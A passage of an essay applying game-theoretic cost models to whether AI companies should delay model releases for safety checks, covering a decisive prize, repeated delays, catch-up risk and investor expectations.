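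In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain because a firm that can develop for longer before its rival sees the result can build a bigger lead, and so gains more by cheating. Public leads of a few days are therefore only partly reassuring when companies can use models internally for months before releasing them, as Anthropic apparently did with Mythos Preview. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's capability. But teams in their model choose once and can't respond to each other, whereas firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can start racing again as soon as they see a rival do so.

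### Adding a decisive prize

All the costs in the two-company game are small next to what a company might gain by controlling transformative AI. Suppose there is a prize, *W*, worth 100,000, or a thousand months of the whole industry's profits. If delaying lowers the company's chance of winning it by *q*, the total cost becomes:

**Cost of delaying alone = commercial cost + q × W**

One percentage point of the prize is worth 1,000, more than twice the commercial cost of the delay even when half the customers never return. With no stickiness, checking alone is worthwhile only if *q* is below 0.04 percentage points.

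Such a prize also makes checking more valuable if a disaster would destroy the prize. For a company with a 50% chance of winning, a rise of two percentage points in the risk of disaster lowers its expected winnings by 1,000 as well. A prize ten times as large would multiply both amounts by ten, so beyond a certain point the size of the prize no longer affects the decision. The company only has to compare how much checking lowers the risk of disaster with how much it lowers the company's chance of winning.

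That comparison still favors racing if the rival would cause the disaster anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleakest conclusion of these works, that players race no matter how big the catastrophe they all risk if the winner gains a large enough advantage. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue more hopefully that self-interest could push countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

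The effect of a delay today on *q* depends on how much of the delay remains when the prize is decided. If AI research is about to take off, a company that is three months behind now will still be three months behind when it does. If the decisive moment is years away and companies keep copying one another, the company may have caught up completely by then.

Gan's odds give a rough idea of the amounts. In a race between two equal companies, being three months behind lowers a company's chance of winning from 50% to about 44%. Suppose also that copying closes half of the remaining gap every six months:

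| When the prize is decided | Remaining delay | Fall in the chance of winning | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 3 months | 5.6 points | 5,600 |
| After 1 year | 23 days | 1.4 points | 1,400 |
| After 2 years | 6 days | 0.35 points | 350 |
| After 4 years | 9 hours | 0.02 points | 22 |

If all customers return, then after about three and a half years the total cost falls below 100, the value of checking. Until then, the prize of controlling transformative AI is enough by itself to make a company race. The prize is so large that even a small chance of a six-day lead winning it adds more to the cost than lost sales do, although it is hard to believe that so short a lead could be enough.

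The rate of copying in this example is invented. Without copying, the delay wouldn't shrink, and automated research might lengthen it. Short leads in today's market make a small *q* more likely, but only if the forces that shorten them still work when it matters.

### One delay and a delay every time

When leads are short, a delayed release can also lose a company its whole lead. After GPT-4, the median developer spent about eleven weeks at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model that would have led for eleven weeks never leads if it comes out three months late, because a better rival is already on sale by then. With the same delay, GPT-4, which led for 352 days, would have lost only about a quarter of its time at the top.

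The two losses are similar in length, at 77 days for the typical later model and 91 days for GPT-4. But the company with the short lead loses all the extra profit it was counting on to help pay for the model. It may also miss the customers who choose their first supplier during those weeks.

A company that delays every model loses more. Suppose both companies in the game plan a release every six months, and one always adds a three-month check. That company is behind half the time. Over three years it loses 20 a month for 18 months, or 360, even if its customers come back after every delay. If each of the six checks is worth 100, they are worth 600 in total, which is still more than the loss.

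Now suppose that releases come every three months and the check still takes three months. The careful company is always behind, so its customers have no reason to return, and it loses 720 over the same period. If the smaller, more frequent releases make checking worth no more in total than before, the benefit is still 600 and the dilemma returns. A fixed delay uses up more of each model's life when models are replaced faster, which is the best argument against the view that short leads make restraint cheap.

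A careful company that delays each model by three months is still three months behind whenever a decisive moment comes, and loses 5,600 on the earlier assumptions. If each check also delays the start of the next model, the delays add up. After four checks the company is a year behind, its chance of winning falls to 29%, and it loses about 21,000.

The conditions that keep leads short also help a company that has held back a model once. It can study the model its rival released, copy the methods (as Anthropic reportedly did with OpenAI's reasoning method), and release its own next model. A company can also train its next model while it checks the current one, so the delays don't accumulate. The rival has to keep improving to hold the customers it has just won.

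A shorter check can solve much of the remaining problem. If the careful company cut its check to one month and released every three months, it would be behind a third of the time and lose 240 over three years, well below the 600. The speed of safety work therefore matters commercially. A developer that can test a model thoroughly in four weeks can afford to do so for every release, while one that needs three months may be able to afford it only occasionally.

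A careful company that falls behind a rival can't always recover easily. Customers may have signed contracts or rebuilt their software around the rival's model. The decisive moment may come during the delay, and no later model could make up for missing it. A company with large computing bills could run short of money before its sales recover, though Anthropic at least has enough to survive a single delay. If the rival got ahead by doing something the careful company refuses to do, such as letting AI systems run research with little supervision, the careful company can't copy the method without giving up its restraint.

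Trying to catch up can be dangerous. In an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race in which they could advance safely or take a faster, unsafe route. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe route, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier moves. This was a game, but a developer under pressure from its investors could easily behave the same way. It might spend three months checking one model, then skip the checks on the next to make up the time.

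### What companies and investors expect

Developers decide whether to delay based on their beliefs about *r* and *q*, because they don't know the actual values. A mistaken belief can therefore start a race as easily as a correct one.

Suppose all the customers in the game would return after a delay, but both companies think a tenth would stay away. Each estimates the cost of delaying alone at 132 when it is really 60, so each releases its model unchecked and both get 0. Either could have gained 40 by checking alone, and if both had checked, each would have got 200. Neither discovers the mistake, because neither ever delays a model.

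Overestimating how many customers will return also costs a company money. If it expects all of them back, it will delay release to check its model, and if half of them stay with the rival, it ends up 320 worse off. Executives who fear blame for such a loss may prefer to release early, since nobody can show them the profit they would have made by waiting.

A company that depends on outside money may also have to act on its investors' beliefs even when it doesn't share them, because their reaction to a delay can matter more than that of customers. If the prospect of a delay had lowered the price of Anthropic's November share sale by 2%, the company would have raised about $1.6 billion less. That is roughly twice the revenue it may have lost by holding back Mythos Preview.

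The value of racing depends partly on what investors hope for. Karpf points out that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares, boasted of a total addressable market of $30 trillion, meaning the sales it could make if it won every possible customer. That is about 370 times its run-rate revenue in November. One percent of that market would be worth $300 billion a year, so an investor who believes the figure cares far more about Anthropic's position in ten years than about sales lost in one quarter. If that investor thinks a short delay could permanently weaken that position, the delay looks reckless even if it costs little. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals without self-improving AI, which suggests that Anthropic has encouraged this way of thinking.

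However, investors don't always punish restraint. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its delays in November. If investors come to expect that a few weeks' delay does little lasting harm, executives have less reason to fear one. That expectation would be partly self-fulfilling, because the company could still raise money cheaply.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing may overestimate what they would gain, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. When a company speeds up because it expects a decisive prize, it gives its rivals evidence that they should expect one too. They then speed up, which seems to confirm that the first company was right to hurry.

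*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* proposes, among other remedies, correcting mistaken beliefs about what companies gain and lose by cooperating. In principle, a developer could help correct beliefs about the commercial cost by publishing how many customers left during a delay and how many had returned six months later, although this would also show rivals how easily they could take its business. Nobody can publish similar figures for the decisive prize, because no company has yet won or lost it.
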